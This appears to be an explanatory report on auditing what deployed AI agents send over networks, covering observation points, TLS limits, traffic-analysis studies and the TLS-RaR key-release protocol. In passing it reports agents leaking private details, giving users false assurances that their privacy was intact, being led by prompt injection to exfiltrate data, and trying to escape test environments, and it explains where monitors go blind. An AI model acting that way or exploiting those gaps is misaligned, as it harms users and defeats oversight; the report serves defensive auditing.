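# Monitoring What Deployed AI Agents Send Out

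## What AI agents send out and where it can be observed

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on computers and networks with little step-by-step direction. People use agents to write software, answer email, fill in forms and buy things. Nearly all of this work sends data to other computers, usually over encrypted connections, and the person an agent works for often has no direct way to check what it sent. Checking requires a record of the traffic, and what that record contains depends heavily on where the traffic is recorded.

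An agent runs in a loop. Software around the model sends it the task and everything gathered so far, and the model replies with text. If the reply asks for a tool (open this page, run this command), the software runs the tool, adds the result to what it has gathered, and sends all of it to the model again. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, defines an agent in nearly the same way, as a generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) counts software as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A script of a few dozen lines meets these conditions as easily as a commercial product does, but it has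 no privacy policy.

Suppose a woman asks an agent on her laptop to book a skin check at a dermatology clinic. The agent reads her calendar to find free hours, opens the clinic's booking page, picks a slot and fills in the form. In the optional notes box, it writes that she can't come on Tuesday morning because of couples counselling, although the clinic needed to know, at most, that she was unavailable then.

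Agents can disclose private information by mistake during ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave 20 everyday errands to three models from 2024 and found that 81 to 88 per cent of the resulting tool calls included at least one private detail the tool didn't need. One weather query included the words "cardiology appointment at 2pm". In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 much newer agents, and 12 of them disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios. These rates overstate the everyday risk because a search procedure selected the scenarios for being likely to provoke disclosures, and Goel and Gurevych use the rates only to compare agents. The rates differ widely between agents, with Claude Opus 4.7 leaking in 14 per cent of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98 per cent.

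### The outbound channels

Outbound communication is anything that an agent or its software causes to leave the system it runs on. The request to the model is the easiest channel to forget. Unless the model runs on the user's own machine, the software has to send out everything the model needs to read. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists all user prompts and model outputs among the data that cross the network when someone uses Claude Code, its coding agent. So in the booking errand, the calendar, including the counselling entry, reaches the model's provider before the agent opens the clinic's site.

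Tool calls are structured requests that the model writes and the software carries out. Some, such as reading a file, never leave the machine. Others go to an outside service for weather, maps or calendars, whose operator has its own data policies. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. A tool server that uses it may run on the same laptop or be hosted elsewhere, and the user sees the same tool name either way.

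Different kinds of web request can produce different traffic at the user's end. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded agents' network traffic alongside their session logs. When Claude Code searches the web, the user's traffic goes mostly to the model's provider, because the provider runs the search. When it fetches a specific page, the traffic also includes name lookups and a direct download.

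An agent can leak information about its user through the text it writes in messages and forms. A website's operator also receives the agent's clicks, scrolling and filter choices, and Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPILLage* that these disclose information too. For example, an agent that types only "glucose test strips" and then clicks a filter for the recently divorced reveals its user's marital status.

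Agents also send telemetry, which is data about how the program is running. Claude Code sends usage and reliability metrics to Anthropic, its developer, and error reports to Sentry, a third party. If the user runs the feedback command, Claude Code also uploads the full conversation history, including code. According to Anthropic, the metrics contain no code or file paths, and users can turn off each of these flows. Telemetry and conversations can go to different places. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* describes a desktop app that a company can connect to a model in its own cloud account. The conversation goes only to that account, but crash reports and other operational data still go to Anthropic by default.

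Name lookups are the smallest channel. Before a program can connect to a site, it asks a name server (part of the Domain Name System, DNS) for the site's numerical address. Before Claude Code fetches a page, it also sends the page's host name to Anthropic to be checked against a list of unsafe sites. It does this whichever company hosts the model, and the check has its own off setting, separate from the general switch for nonessential traffic. If the agent in the example fetched the clinic's page this way, Anthropic would receive the clinic's host name even if the model ran in another company's cloud.

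### What TLS hides, and what it leaves visible

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the standard protocol for encrypting traffic between a program and a server. A connection to the clinic goes roughly as follows.

1. The program looks up the clinic's address. Unless it uses one of the newer encrypted forms of DNS, anyone on the path can read the question.
2. It connects to that address and sends a greeting, the ClientHello, which normally contains the server's name in readable form. One machine may host many sites, so the name has to be there somewhere.
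3. The server answers with a certificate, which ties a cryptographic key to a name and bears the signature of a certificate authority. The program checks the signature against its own list of authorities that it trusts.
4. Both sides agree on keys and encrypt everything after that, including the address of the particular page, the contents of the form and the replies.

Encryption leaves metadata visible: the addresses at both ends, the size, timing, direction and frequency of the packets, and often the server's name. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) lists who can collect it, from the administrator of the local Wi-Fi to internet providers and the governments that monitor undersea cables.

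The server's name is starting to disappear from that list. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), a standard published in March 2026, has the program send two greetings, one inside the other. The outer greeting names only the company that receives traffic for the site, such as a content-delivery network with thousands of customers. The inner greeting contains the site's real name, encrypted with a key that the company has published. Someone on the path can tell that the laptop has connected to that network, but not to which of its customers. Rescorla and colleagues note that this isn't enough by itself, because an unencrypted name lookup or an address used by only one site still reveals the destination. The standard was designed to protect against eavesdroppers, but it also hides the site's name from a laptop's owner who watches the traffic from the home router.

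An owner who wants to read the contents can try TLS interception. A proxy on the path answers the program in the clinic's place, using a certificate it has created and signed with its own authority. The program accepts the certificate only if that authority is on its trusted list, so the owner has to add it first. The proxy then decrypts the traffic, records it, encrypts it again and passes it on to the real clinic. Attackers can use the same method. APNIC's *How effective is HTTPS/TLS usage in the consumer IoT ecosystem?* (2022) describes a 2011 case in which somebody used a rogue certificate from the authority DigiNotar to intercept the Gmail traffic of an estimated 300,000 people in Iran.

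Partly for that reason, some programs ignore the machine's list of trusted authorities and accept only a certificate or key that their supplier has built in, which is called certificate pinning. The proxy's certificate fails the check, the program drops the connection, and the owner learns only that the program tried to connect. Owners of household devices mostly can't add an authority at all, and researchers who study these devices have had to rely on metadata for much of the traffic.

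### Five places to make a record

An observation point is a place where someone can record outbound communication. An agent has five, starting at the agent itself and ending at the computer that receives the data.

The first source is the agent's own application log, which in its fullest form is a transcript of inputs, outputs and tool calls, plus the model's written reasoning where the supplier keeps it. Claude Code saves transcripts on the user's machine as plain text, for 30 days by default. Anthropic also offers traces that link each user prompt to the model requests and tool runs it triggered, but these are off by default. Other products offer much less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed the documentation of 30 widely used agents and found detailed action traces with visible reasoning for ten, and only summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces for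 another six.

In the booking errand, a good transcript records almost everything, including the calendar entry, the form and the sentence in the notes box, in order. It omits whatever the model did not ask for. For example, if the clinic's page carries an analytics script that reports clicks to an advertising company, the agent's browser sends those reports but the transcript does not show them. Shell commands leave a larger gap. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) observes that a log of this kind may show a successful "execute script" call and nothing about what the script then did. An agent's closing summary is even weaker evidence. In the tests behind *AgentTell* (2026), agents revealed private facts through the options they clicked, while users saw a completed task and often an assurance that their privacy was intact.

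The host, the operating system of the machine the agent runs on, sits below the application. A monitor here can tie each connection to the process that opened it. With enough privileges, it can also copy data just before the program encrypts them, which avoids the problem with certificates. It would catch both the notes box and the analytics script. But it can't show why the agent acted. Zheng and colleagues write that, to a system-level monitor, an agent that writes a data-analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent that writes a malicious one. A host monitor can also have blind spots. Canale and Soulis's detector, which runs on Windows, could not see into virtual machines or containers from the host.

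The gateway is the router or proxy through which traffic leaves the local network. Without interception, someone recording there gets only metadata: a connection to the model's provider, then one to a host whose name contains the word dermatology, then a few kilobytes uploaded. The clinic's name is sensitive by itself, but the counselling remark is only a couple of dozen characters long, too short to detect from packet sizes. Patterns across a whole session are more informative. Li and colleagues tried 13 existing methods on their recordings, and the best could tell which of five broad kinds of task an agent was doing 73 per cent of the time. With interception, the gateway yields the full text, including the remark. Even then, Canale and Soulis stress, the gateway doesn't show which process made a connection, so an approved application and a home-made script that call the same provider look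 alike. The gateway also misses traffic from laptops when they are used outside the local network.

The provider, which hosts the model, receives the task, the calendar and the sentence the model composed, all in readable form, and may keep them. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days. Consumers who allow training on their data agree to five years, and some organisations arrange for no retention at all. The provider could therefore reconstruct the counselling slip almost perfectly. It would know much less about what local software, such as the analytics script, did without reporting back to the model. The user, or an auditor (someone who checks an agent's conduct and is neither its user nor its supplier), can see these records only if the provider agrees.

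The last place to observe what an agent sends is the destination. The clinic's server decrypts the form, so staff can read all of it. They cannot see the original request or the agent's reasoning, so they cannot tell whether the patient wanted the remark included. They may also not know that an agent filled in the form. Of the 30 products in the survey by Staufer and colleagues, seven published stable identifiers that websites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a site could verify where they came from. Each destination also receives only the data sent to it, so the clinic cannot see what the agent sent to a maps service ten seconds earlier.

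### When the agent runs in the provider's cloud

All of this assumed that the agent runs on the user's laptop, but many agents run elsewhere. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and the web version of Claude Code runs in virtual machines that Anthropic manages. If the booking errand runs on a service like these, the laptop exchanges encrypted traffic only with the provider, and the connection to the clinic starts in a data centre. A monitor on the laptop or the home router records that the woman used the service and for how long.

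The observation points still exist, but the provider now controls the host and the gateway as well as the model's servers. Anthropic sends all outbound traffic from its cloud sessions through a proxy that keeps an audit log. That log is probably a better record than most households or offices could make themselves, but the company whose product someone might want to check holds it. The user keeps whatever transcript the product displays, and can ask the clinic. The two arrangements can overlap, since a local copy of Claude Code that has the provider run its web searches is working partly in the cloud.

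### What a record has to answer

How much someone has learned from a record of this kind depends on how well they can tell where the data went, what the agent or its software sent, what caused it to do so, and whether the record is complete.

Metadata often shows where an agent's data goes, but not always. An agent may reach its model through a reseller that offers hundreds of models at one address, or through a relay with an innocuous name. In either case, the visible destination is only the first place the data goes. Monitoring on the user's side also can't show what the clinic does with the form after receiving it.

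To answer the second question, an observer must be able to read the contents and then judge them. Zharmagambetov (2025), in *AgentDAM*, applies the principle of data minimisation, under which an agent should use a sensitive item only if the task needs it. This is difficult because a request in everyday language does not fix which data it requires, which *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the semantic boundary problem. For example, "Book me a skin check" leaves open whether to mention medication. Goel and Gurevych rely instead on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information should fit the setting the information came from. Mentioning the counselling appointment to the counsellor's receptionist is appropriate, but mentioning it to a dermatologist's would be odd. *It Takes Two* (2026) includes a similar test case, in which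 an agent with access to a patient's prescriptions, conditions and insurance details has to email a doctor's office about a change of contact information and nothing else.

The booking agent simply overshared, but prompt injection could have led it to write the same sentence. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads, which the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, the clinic's page could have contained hidden text telling AI assistants to copy the patient's weekly commitments into the notes box. If an intruder had planted that text and then collected the answers, the result would be exfiltration, the movement of data to a recipient who is not authorised to have it. The form leaving the laptop could be byte-for-byte identical in both cases. To tell them apart, an observer needs a record of what the agent had read beforehand. The transcript contains that record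 and the model's provider has it, but the gateway does not have it without interception. NIST similarly separates attacks, such as prompt injection and deliberately planted backdoors, from harm caused by models that nobody has tampered with.

Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish, because it means showing that nothing is missing from the record. A transcript that shows one form and one remark is good evidence that the agent sent them, but poor evidence that it sent nothing else. Showing that requires a record made at a point all the traffic had to pass through, and confirmation that recording was on the whole time.

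None of these records would have kept the remark from reaching the clinic. Observing and blocking are separate jobs, even where the same software does both. Recording can be slow, and an analyst can return to the data weeks later with a better question. Blocking software has to decide within moments, and a wrong decision makes the errand fail. Canale and Soulis built a detector that blocks nothing, arguing that bans without visibility push people towards channels that are harder to see. Li and Xu took a middle course, with software that sits between agent and tool and removes surplus details from each call before it is sent. Egress gateways, proxies through which all of an agent's connections must pass, usually refuse any destination that isn't on a list of permitted ones, called an allowlist. The clinic would be on that list, so the remark would go through.

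## What encrypted traffic reveals: studies of smart-home devices and AI agents

Researchers have studied household devices through their traffic metadata for about a decade, mostly because they had no better option. A smart speaker or a doorbell keeps no log that its owner can read, and the owner usually can't install anything on it. But the owner does control the router, so researchers developed a way to audit closed devices from there. Several groups have since tried parts of the method on language models and agents, with mixed results.

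### Auditing a device that nobody can open

1. Connect the device through a computer that the researchers control, and record every packet.
2. Sort the packets by the server at the other end. The device's own name lookups usually give the server's name, and public registers give its owner.
3. Test whether the contents look encrypted.
4. Make the device do one known thing, such as switching on, many times over. Compare that traffic with what the device sends when nobody touches it.

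After the fourth step, the researchers know which traffic goes with which action. If one of those traffic patterns appears when the room is empty, the device may have done something nobody asked for.

For *A Smart Home is No Castle*, Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster (2017) recorded the traffic of four smart-home devices, using a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) as the Wi-Fi router. All four devices encrypted their traffic, so the researchers plotted only the bytes per second exchanged with each server. This was enough to show when a user slept. A Sense sleep monitor sent bursts of data at 12:30, when the user went to bed, at 6:30, when the user got up briefly, and at 9:15, when the user got up for good. A Nest camera sent far more data while streaming than while waiting, and its traffic spiked when a black square moved on a screen in front of it. A WeMo power switch's traffic spiked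 every time it was turned on or off, even with the physical button, because the icon in the phone app has to match the switch's state.

The fourth device, an Amazon Echo speaker, is the closest to an AI agent, since it takes requests in ordinary language. Apthorpe and his co-authors asked it three questions, three times over, at two-minute intervals. Traffic to a single Amazon address spiked with each question. The plot shows when somebody spoke to the Echo, but not whether they asked about the weather or the distance to Paris. Similarly, the WeMo plot doesn't show whether the switch went on or off.

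Ren, Dubois and colleagues (2019), in *Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices*, scaled the method up to 81 devices, 46 in a lab at Northeastern University in Boston and 35 at Imperial College London. The labs had 26 models in common, so the study covered 55 distinct models. The team ran 34,586 controlled experiments. Most were automated, with software tapping the phone apps and a loudspeaker playing synthetic voice commands, and most automated actions were repeated at least 30 times. The team also recorded the idle devices' traffic overnight for a week, and let 36 people use the Boston lab, furnished as a studio flat, for six months.

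The study's best-known figure, that 72 of the 81 devices contacted at least one company other than the manufacturer, mostly reflects rented servers. Ren and colleagues separated "support parties", which rent out servers and network capacity, from third parties such as advertisers and trackers. Across all their experiments, the US devices contacted 98 support destinations and only 7 third-party ones, and the UK devices 87 and 5. Amazon alone received traffic from 31 of the US devices and 24 of the UK ones, and could learn a lot from this about what people have at home and when they use it. Nearly all the televisions connected to Netflix although nobody had set up a Netflix account, which is a clearer case of unwanted contact. Of the US devices, 56 per cent contacted servers outside their region, as did 84 per cent of the UK devices.

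Wireshark, the standard tool for reading recorded traffic, couldn't identify the protocol for 46 per cent of the traffic in Ren and colleagues' study. They therefore tested for encryption by measuring entropy, which here means how random the bytes look on a scale from 0 to 1. Encrypted data should look random, so they counted anything above 0.8 as probably encrypted, anything below 0.4 as probably unencrypted, and the rest as unknown. Entropy didn't always distinguish the two. Text that they encrypted with one common software library averaged 0.73, in the unknown band, while unencrypted video scored 0.87, slightly more than TLS traffic, so they had to identify video by other means. Every device sent some unencrypted data, though it seldom contained personal details. For 38 of the 46 US devices, more than a quarter of the traffic stayed in the unknown band.

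The researchers had first tried TLS interception, but they dropped it because it failed most of the time and made devices malfunction. Paracha, Dubois and colleagues (2021), in *IoTLS*, later tested 32 household devices and found 11 that were open to interception because they accepted certificates they should have refused. Without a device's cooperation in decryption, then, an auditor can read traffic mainly from badly built products.

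Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to infer what a device was doing, using only statistics on packet sizes and the gaps between packets. They trained it on 70 per cent of their labelled recordings and tested it on the rest. They called a device's activity inferrable if the classifier's F1 score was above 0.75. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are right with the share of real events it detects, and a perfect score is 1. Activity was inferrable for 30 of the 81 devices, most of them cameras and televisions, which send the most data.

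Ren and colleagues then ran the most accurate classifiers on the idle recordings. In 28 hours, a Zmodo doorbell in the US lab produced 1,845 bursts of traffic that matched what it sends when someone moves in front of it. The researchers could not determine why cameras in an empty lab did this. Something in the room may have set them off, or the cameras may capture video by design. Many "power on" detections came from devices that had lost their Wi-Fi connection and reconnected.

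The six months of ordinary use gave firmer results. The classifier flagged a Ring doorbell that recorded video whenever somebody moved in front of it, a feature disclosed only in the fine print of the privacy policy. When the researchers logged into the account to check, they found that viewing the recordings required a monthly fee. They investigated the Alexa speakers because participants complained that the devices kept activating during normal conversation. A sentence such as "I like Star Trek" could activate a speaker, which then typically sent the whole sentence to Amazon before detecting the error. Traffic analysis gave the researchers some good leads, but they needed an account, a log or a second experiment to learn what had happened.

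### Replies that arrive a word at a time

Language models also leak information through the way they deliver text. A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. TLS hides the text but not its length, because an encrypted message is as long as its contents plus a small constant. Someone watching the connection can therefore see the token lengths and the pauses between them. Canale and Soulis report that Weiss and colleagues used the lengths to reconstruct 27 per cent of an assistant's responses and to infer the topic of 53 per cent.

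In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could identify conversations about a chosen topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and inserted random extra spaces so that no provider could answer from a stored copy. They recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, trained three kinds of classifier on them, and held back a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing.

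The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 per cent when a classifier ranks every target conversation above all the non-target ones. The best classifier scored above 98 per cent for 12 of the 28 models, according to the paper's table of results, although its text gives the number as 17. The lowest score was 71 per cent, for one of Amazon's Nova models. Google's Gemini models also leaked less than most, possibly because Google sends many tokens at once.

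A real eavesdropper would have to find a few such conversations among a huge number of others. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering, and estimated that for 17 models an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms. Their data can't support that estimate. Even if a classifier had wrongly flagged none of the 11,716 background questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 4,000, which at 10,000 to one would mean two or three false alarms for every conversation about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or do caution that the projection should be read conservatively. They also tested only one topic, on models from 2025 and earlier, before OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI changed their services in response to the findings. Some other providers declined to make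 changes or never replied.

This leak matters much more to an eavesdropper than to someone checking on their own agent, who already knows what they asked. An audit is also concerned with what the agent sends out, but the word-by-word pattern appears in the reply coming back from the model. A prompt or a completed form leaves in one piece, so the observer learns little more than its total length.

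### Recognising agents by their traffic

An agent's traffic has more structure than a chatbot's. For example, a web search produces one burst for the retrieval and another for the summary, while image generation produces a description, a wait and then a large transfer. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* describes AgentPrint, a classifier which recognises such patterns from packet counts and data volumes in short slices of time. In 87 per cent of cases it identified which of 50 agents a person was using, and in 94 per cent it identified which of five kinds of activity the agent was carrying out. So even when an agent runs in a provider's cloud, an observer on the user's side may be able to tell a web search from image generation.

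The researchers got these figures using prompts written to make each agent perform its main function, much as Ren and colleagues had triggered light bulbs. They did this because an email-writing agent answers a casual health question like any chatbot would. People ask agents for all sorts of things, so accuracy in ordinary use is probably lower. The classifier still performed fairly well when the test included agents absent from its training data, with a median F1 score above 0.80.

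The mix of agents a person uses can also reveal their occupation. The researchers used this mix to guess which of 12 occupational groups a person belonged to, making three guesses for each person. One of the three was right for 74 per cent of simulated users in jobs where language models are useful and for 69 per cent of 49 real participants, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) takes a related approach to web browsing. It uses the lengths and timing of 1,000 consecutive packets to try to tell types of user apart by browsing style, even when they visit the same sites.

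Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, report even higher accuracy. From packet sizes and timing, they correctly identified which of ten models had produced a reply in 98 per cent of cases, and which of six categories a prompt belonged to in 77 per cent. For teams of agents working together, they distinguished ten kinds of task with up to 91 per cent accuracy, and could still detect the task from a single team member's traffic. But their observer's job is easy, because it knows every possible answer in advance and exactly where each task starts and ends in the recording. The ten models came from a public download site, and the teams of agents all ran on one small model hosted locally, so the recordings contain little of the noise of a real network.

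None of this shows an auditor whether the agent did anything wrong. Li and colleagues tested whether their 13 methods could detect that, using 209 recordings of agent traffic, of which 20 came from agents doing something malicious. A method that never raised an alarm would have been 90.4 per cent accurate on these recordings, so it means little that all 13 scored above 90 per cent. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

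Four of the methods caught nearly every run in which the agent attacked a website, which involves scanning and probing that shows up in the traffic. They caught none of the runs in which the agent tried to escape from an isolated test environment or wrote malicious code. Writing malware produces network traffic very similar to that of writing any other program.

Some methods did much better. Deep Fingerprinting, originally developed to recognise websites, caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and raised only two false alarms among the 189 harmless ones. But Li and colleagues split the recordings at random within each task, so they had trained the classifiers on other runs of the same three malicious tasks. There is no reason to expect the same accuracy on a kind of misuse that was not in the training data. Two false alarms in 189 is about 1 per cent, so a company whose agents run 1,000 tasks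 a day would have to investigate about ten harmless ones daily.

Li and colleagues also used the classifiers to sort each step within a task, such as searching, fetching a page or writing code, into one of 47 groups. The classifiers were right 36 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for always guessing "search".

### What the list of sites reveals

In those tests, Li and colleagues hid the server addresses, so the classifiers could use only sizes and timing. Someone monitoring traffic at a real router can usually see the addresses, and often the sites' names too. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, measured how much the names reveal.

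A research agent answers a question by searching the web, reading what it finds and writing a report. The agents that Jeong and colleagues recorded visited about 65 to 145 sites per question on average, far more than most people would. To work out a user's question, an attacker shows a language model five example lists of sites, each with the question behind it, then gives it a new list and asks for the question. If a user asks about the signs of depression, the agent might visit the sites of clinics, support forums and medical sites, and the model can guess the question from that list.

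GPT-4 compared each guessed question with the real one, scoring their similarity on scales from 0 to 1. In the main test, with 20 questions, the guesses scored 0.77 for matching the goal and 0.74 for matching the type of source needed, but only 0.52 for matching the specific subject. A general rating of similarity was 0.42 with the full list of sites. These scores measure similarity, not the percentage of questions recovered, and a vague guess can earn quite a lot of credit. When the attacker saw only 2 per cent of the sites, or one or two per question, the score for the goal was still 0.35.

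Adding the full address of each page raised the general rating from 0.42 to 0.60, while adding the time of each visit made no consistent difference. TLS hides those page addresses, so encryption does keep useful information about this kind of agent from an observer, but the domain names it leaves visible are more useful to the observer than the timing.

An observer can also build up a profile of a user over several sessions. Jeong and colleagues took 50 invented users, each with 32 traits, from an existing dataset and simulated a week of questions for each. They recovered up to 19 traits with high accuracy for some users. Health insurance, veteran status and employment were the easiest to infer, and habits and lifestyle were harder. The invented users may be easier to profile than real people because a language model wrote their questions to reflect some of their traits.

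For the attack to work, the agent must run on the user's side, not in the provider's cloud. Site names must also be visible, so encrypted name lookups and Encrypted Client Hello, the new standard that hides the site's name, would remove much of the information the attack uses.

### Why an agent is harder to audit than a light bulb

The method for household devices depends on each device doing only a few things. A switch has two states, and a sleep monitor tracks one bed. Thirty repetitions of "turn on the light" produce 30 similar traffic recordings, so a classifier can learn the pattern and detect it when it occurs at the wrong time. Household devices also usually contact few servers. In the study by Ren and colleagues, one camera stood out because it contacted 52 destinations, while the next busiest device contacted 30.

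A research agent can visit 52 sites to answer one question, then go to different sites for the next. A light bulb contacting a new destination is a notable finding, but agents do this routinely. Repeating a task to learn its traffic pattern is also less useful for agents, because the model may approach the task differently each time. Even a hundred recordings of an agent booking a skin check would be little help in predicting its traffic when it plans a holiday.

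Parts of the method do carry over to agent software. An auditor can list some fixed destinations, such as the model's provider and the services that collect telemetry and error reports, as they would for a television. The idle test should also work well. If the software is left running overnight without a task, any traffic beyond telemetry and update checks needs an explanation. An auditor could also run the same task with telemetry switched on and then off, to check that the setting does what the supplier says. These tests all concern the program around the model, which behaves much like any other device.

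For traffic that the model itself causes, metadata mainly shows where the data went and when. When it revealed more in these studies, it was mostly enough to guess a broad topic or a known task, under favourable conditions. None of the studies recovered a detail as small as a private remark in a form.

### Defences that also hide traffic from auditors

Two studies, one by McDonald and Bar Or and the other by Jeong and colleagues, tested ways to make traffic less revealing. The first three rows of the table give the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting the money-laundering topic, and the last three give the 0-to-1 score for recovering the goal of a question.

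| Defence | Tested by | Attack score without it | Attack score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | McDonald and Bar Or | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.1% | 93.3% |
| Run one decoy task beside the real one | Jeong and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Run five decoy tasks | Jeong and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.57 |
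| Use only a tenth of the sites | Jeong and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The first three rows all concern GPT-4o mini, which the defences protected unusually poorly. For most of the other models tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. McDonald and Bar Or also think that random text, the defence OpenAI and Microsoft adopted, probably makes the attack impractical for now. Fake packets work without slowing the reply, but they double or triple the traffic.

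Using fewer sites seems to offer the best trade-off among the defences for research agents. With a tenth of the sites, a language model rated the agent's reports about as highly as before (8.54 against 8.55), which suggests that most of the visits increased exposure while adding little to the reports. Decoys require more work, since the agent has to do extra research that nobody will read. Their benefit is also hard to estimate from 20 questions, on which three decoys protected the goal slightly less well than one did.

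An internet provider and an auditor at the router see the same packets, so whatever hides traffic from one tends to hide it from the other. Decoys are the clearest example, because an auditor looking for visits that the task didn't call for would find dozens of deliberate ones. The agent's software could keep a list of its decoys, but an outside auditor would then have to trust a list made by the software under audit.

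## Letting an owner decrypt a device's past traffic: the TLS-RaR protocol

Owners can't intercept the traffic of most household devices, because the supplier writes the device's software and runs the server it connects to, and the owner has no access to either. *Trust but Verify*, a 2017 paper by Wilson, Wahby and colleagues at Stanford, proposes a protocol that lets owners read this traffic after it has been sent. The protocol is called TLS-RaR, for "Rotate and Release".

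Agent software often has the same arrangement. When a supplier's app sends prompts or telemetry to the supplier's own servers, one company controls both ends of the connection. A connection to a clinic's website is different, because somebody else runs the other end.

### Rotating and releasing the keys

In a TLS connection, the device and the server encrypt their messages with shared session keys. Anyone who has these keys can write messages as well as read them, so an auditor with the current keys could fake a water meter's readings or send an unlock command to a smart door lock. TLS-RaR prevents this by releasing keys only after the device and server have stopped accepting new messages encrypted with them.

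1. The auditor, a cheap computer on the home network, records all the encrypted traffic to and from the device. It can't read any of it yet, and the supplier needn't know it is there.
2. The owner logs in to the supplier's website and asks for an audit.
3. The device and the server change to new session keys, using functions that TLS already has.
4. The device waits for proof that the server no longer accepts the old keys.
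5. The device sends the auditor the old keys and two hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. One covers all the encrypted messages the device sent under those keys, and the other covers all those it received. The device signs the whole package.
6. The auditor checks the signature and computes the same hashes from its own recording. If they match, it decrypts the recording.

The proof in step 4 prevents an attacker from taking over the connection. Without it, if the device closed the connection and released the keys, an attacker could block the closing message so that the server still treated the connection as open, then use the keys to continue in the device's place.

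TLS 1.3, the current version, changes keys with a message called KeyUpdate, but this message doesn't provide this proof. Either side may send one at any time, so a KeyUpdate from the server may not be a reply to the device's. The device therefore follows its own KeyUpdate with a small request encrypted with the new key and waits for the answer. The request can be an HTTP OPTIONS message, which gets a short reply and has no other effect.

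Winstein, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, had asked for an extra field in KeyUpdate to confirm the key change directly. The request appears in *KeyUpdate and unbounded write obligations* (2016), a thread on the mailing list of the group that writes the TLS standard. The published standard has no such field.

The hashes in step 5 let the auditor check that the messages are the ones that crossed the network. Anyone who obtains the old keys can forge messages that decrypt correctly, but the forgeries would not match the signed hashes.

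### A timeline with three key periods

Suppose a smart speaker opens a connection at 9:00 and keeps it open all day. A recorder on the home network saves every packet, and the owner asks for audits at 12:00 and 15:00.

| Key period | Keys in use | When the auditor receives them | What the auditor can read at 15:01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 to 12:00 | Set 1 | Just after 12:00 | Everything |
| 12:00 to 15:00 | Set 2 | Just after 15:00 | Everything |
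| From 15:00 | Set 3 | After the next key change | Only metadata |

At 13:00 the auditor can read the morning's traffic but not the afternoon's, which uses set 2. The auditor could use set 1 to forge a message from the speaker, but the server would reject it.

The first audit is a surprise inspection because it covers traffic the speaker sent before anyone asked for one. Wilson and colleagues suggest using the first audit to test Amazon's statement that its Alexa devices transmit recordings only from around the time their light is on. Later audits are less of a surprise because the supplier knows about the first request, which its website handled, and could treat that customer's data more carefully from then on.

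When the connection closes, the device cannot confirm that the server has retired the last set of keys, because no message under newer keys follows. Winstein pointed out that even after both sides have sent a closing message, neither can tell whether the other has stopped accepting its key. The device can safely release the last set if the server is known to ignore anything that arrives after the closing messages, or if the application first cancels the login session.

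This affects all the traffic on short connections. Wilson and colleagues recorded a Samsung SmartThings hub that opened a new connection every five minutes to send about 550 bytes, and a Vizio television that made a series of brief connections once a day. To make such traffic auditable, a device would also have to store the keys of closed connections until somebody asked for them.

### Keys the device must withhold under TLS 1.3

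In TLS 1.3, each direction of a connection has a traffic secret, and the software derives from it the record keys that encrypt the messages. At a key change, the software computes the next secret from the present one. The standard's section on *Updating Traffic Secrets* gives the formula:

```
secret(N+1) = HKDF-Expand-Label(secret(N), "traffic upd", "", hash length)
```

HKDF's inputs here are all public except the secret, so anyone with the first secret can compute every later one, and from these the record keys for the rest of the connection. Because HKDF is a one-way function, nobody can practically work backwards from a record key to the secret behind it.

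So under TLS 1.3, the device can safely release the expired record keys and their starting values. It must withhold the current record keys, every traffic secret (including the old ones), and the main secret they all come from. If it released the morning's traffic secret in the example, the auditor could read and forge traffic all afternoon.

*Extended Key Update for Transport Layer Security (TLS) 1.3* (Tschofenig, Tüxen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension that would remove part of this danger. Its key change includes a fresh key exchange, so the new traffic secrets can't be derived from the old ones. The extension was still a draft in July 2026, and both ends of a connection would have to support it.

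### The prototype, its cost and the servers it could use

Wilson and colleagues built a Raspberry Pi 3 temperature sensor, a website with an audit button, and an auditor based on the command-line version of Wireshark. The sensor used TLS 1.2 because TLS 1.3 was unfinished. Their only change to OpenSSL, the sensor's encryption library, was to make it pass the session keys to the application after each key change.

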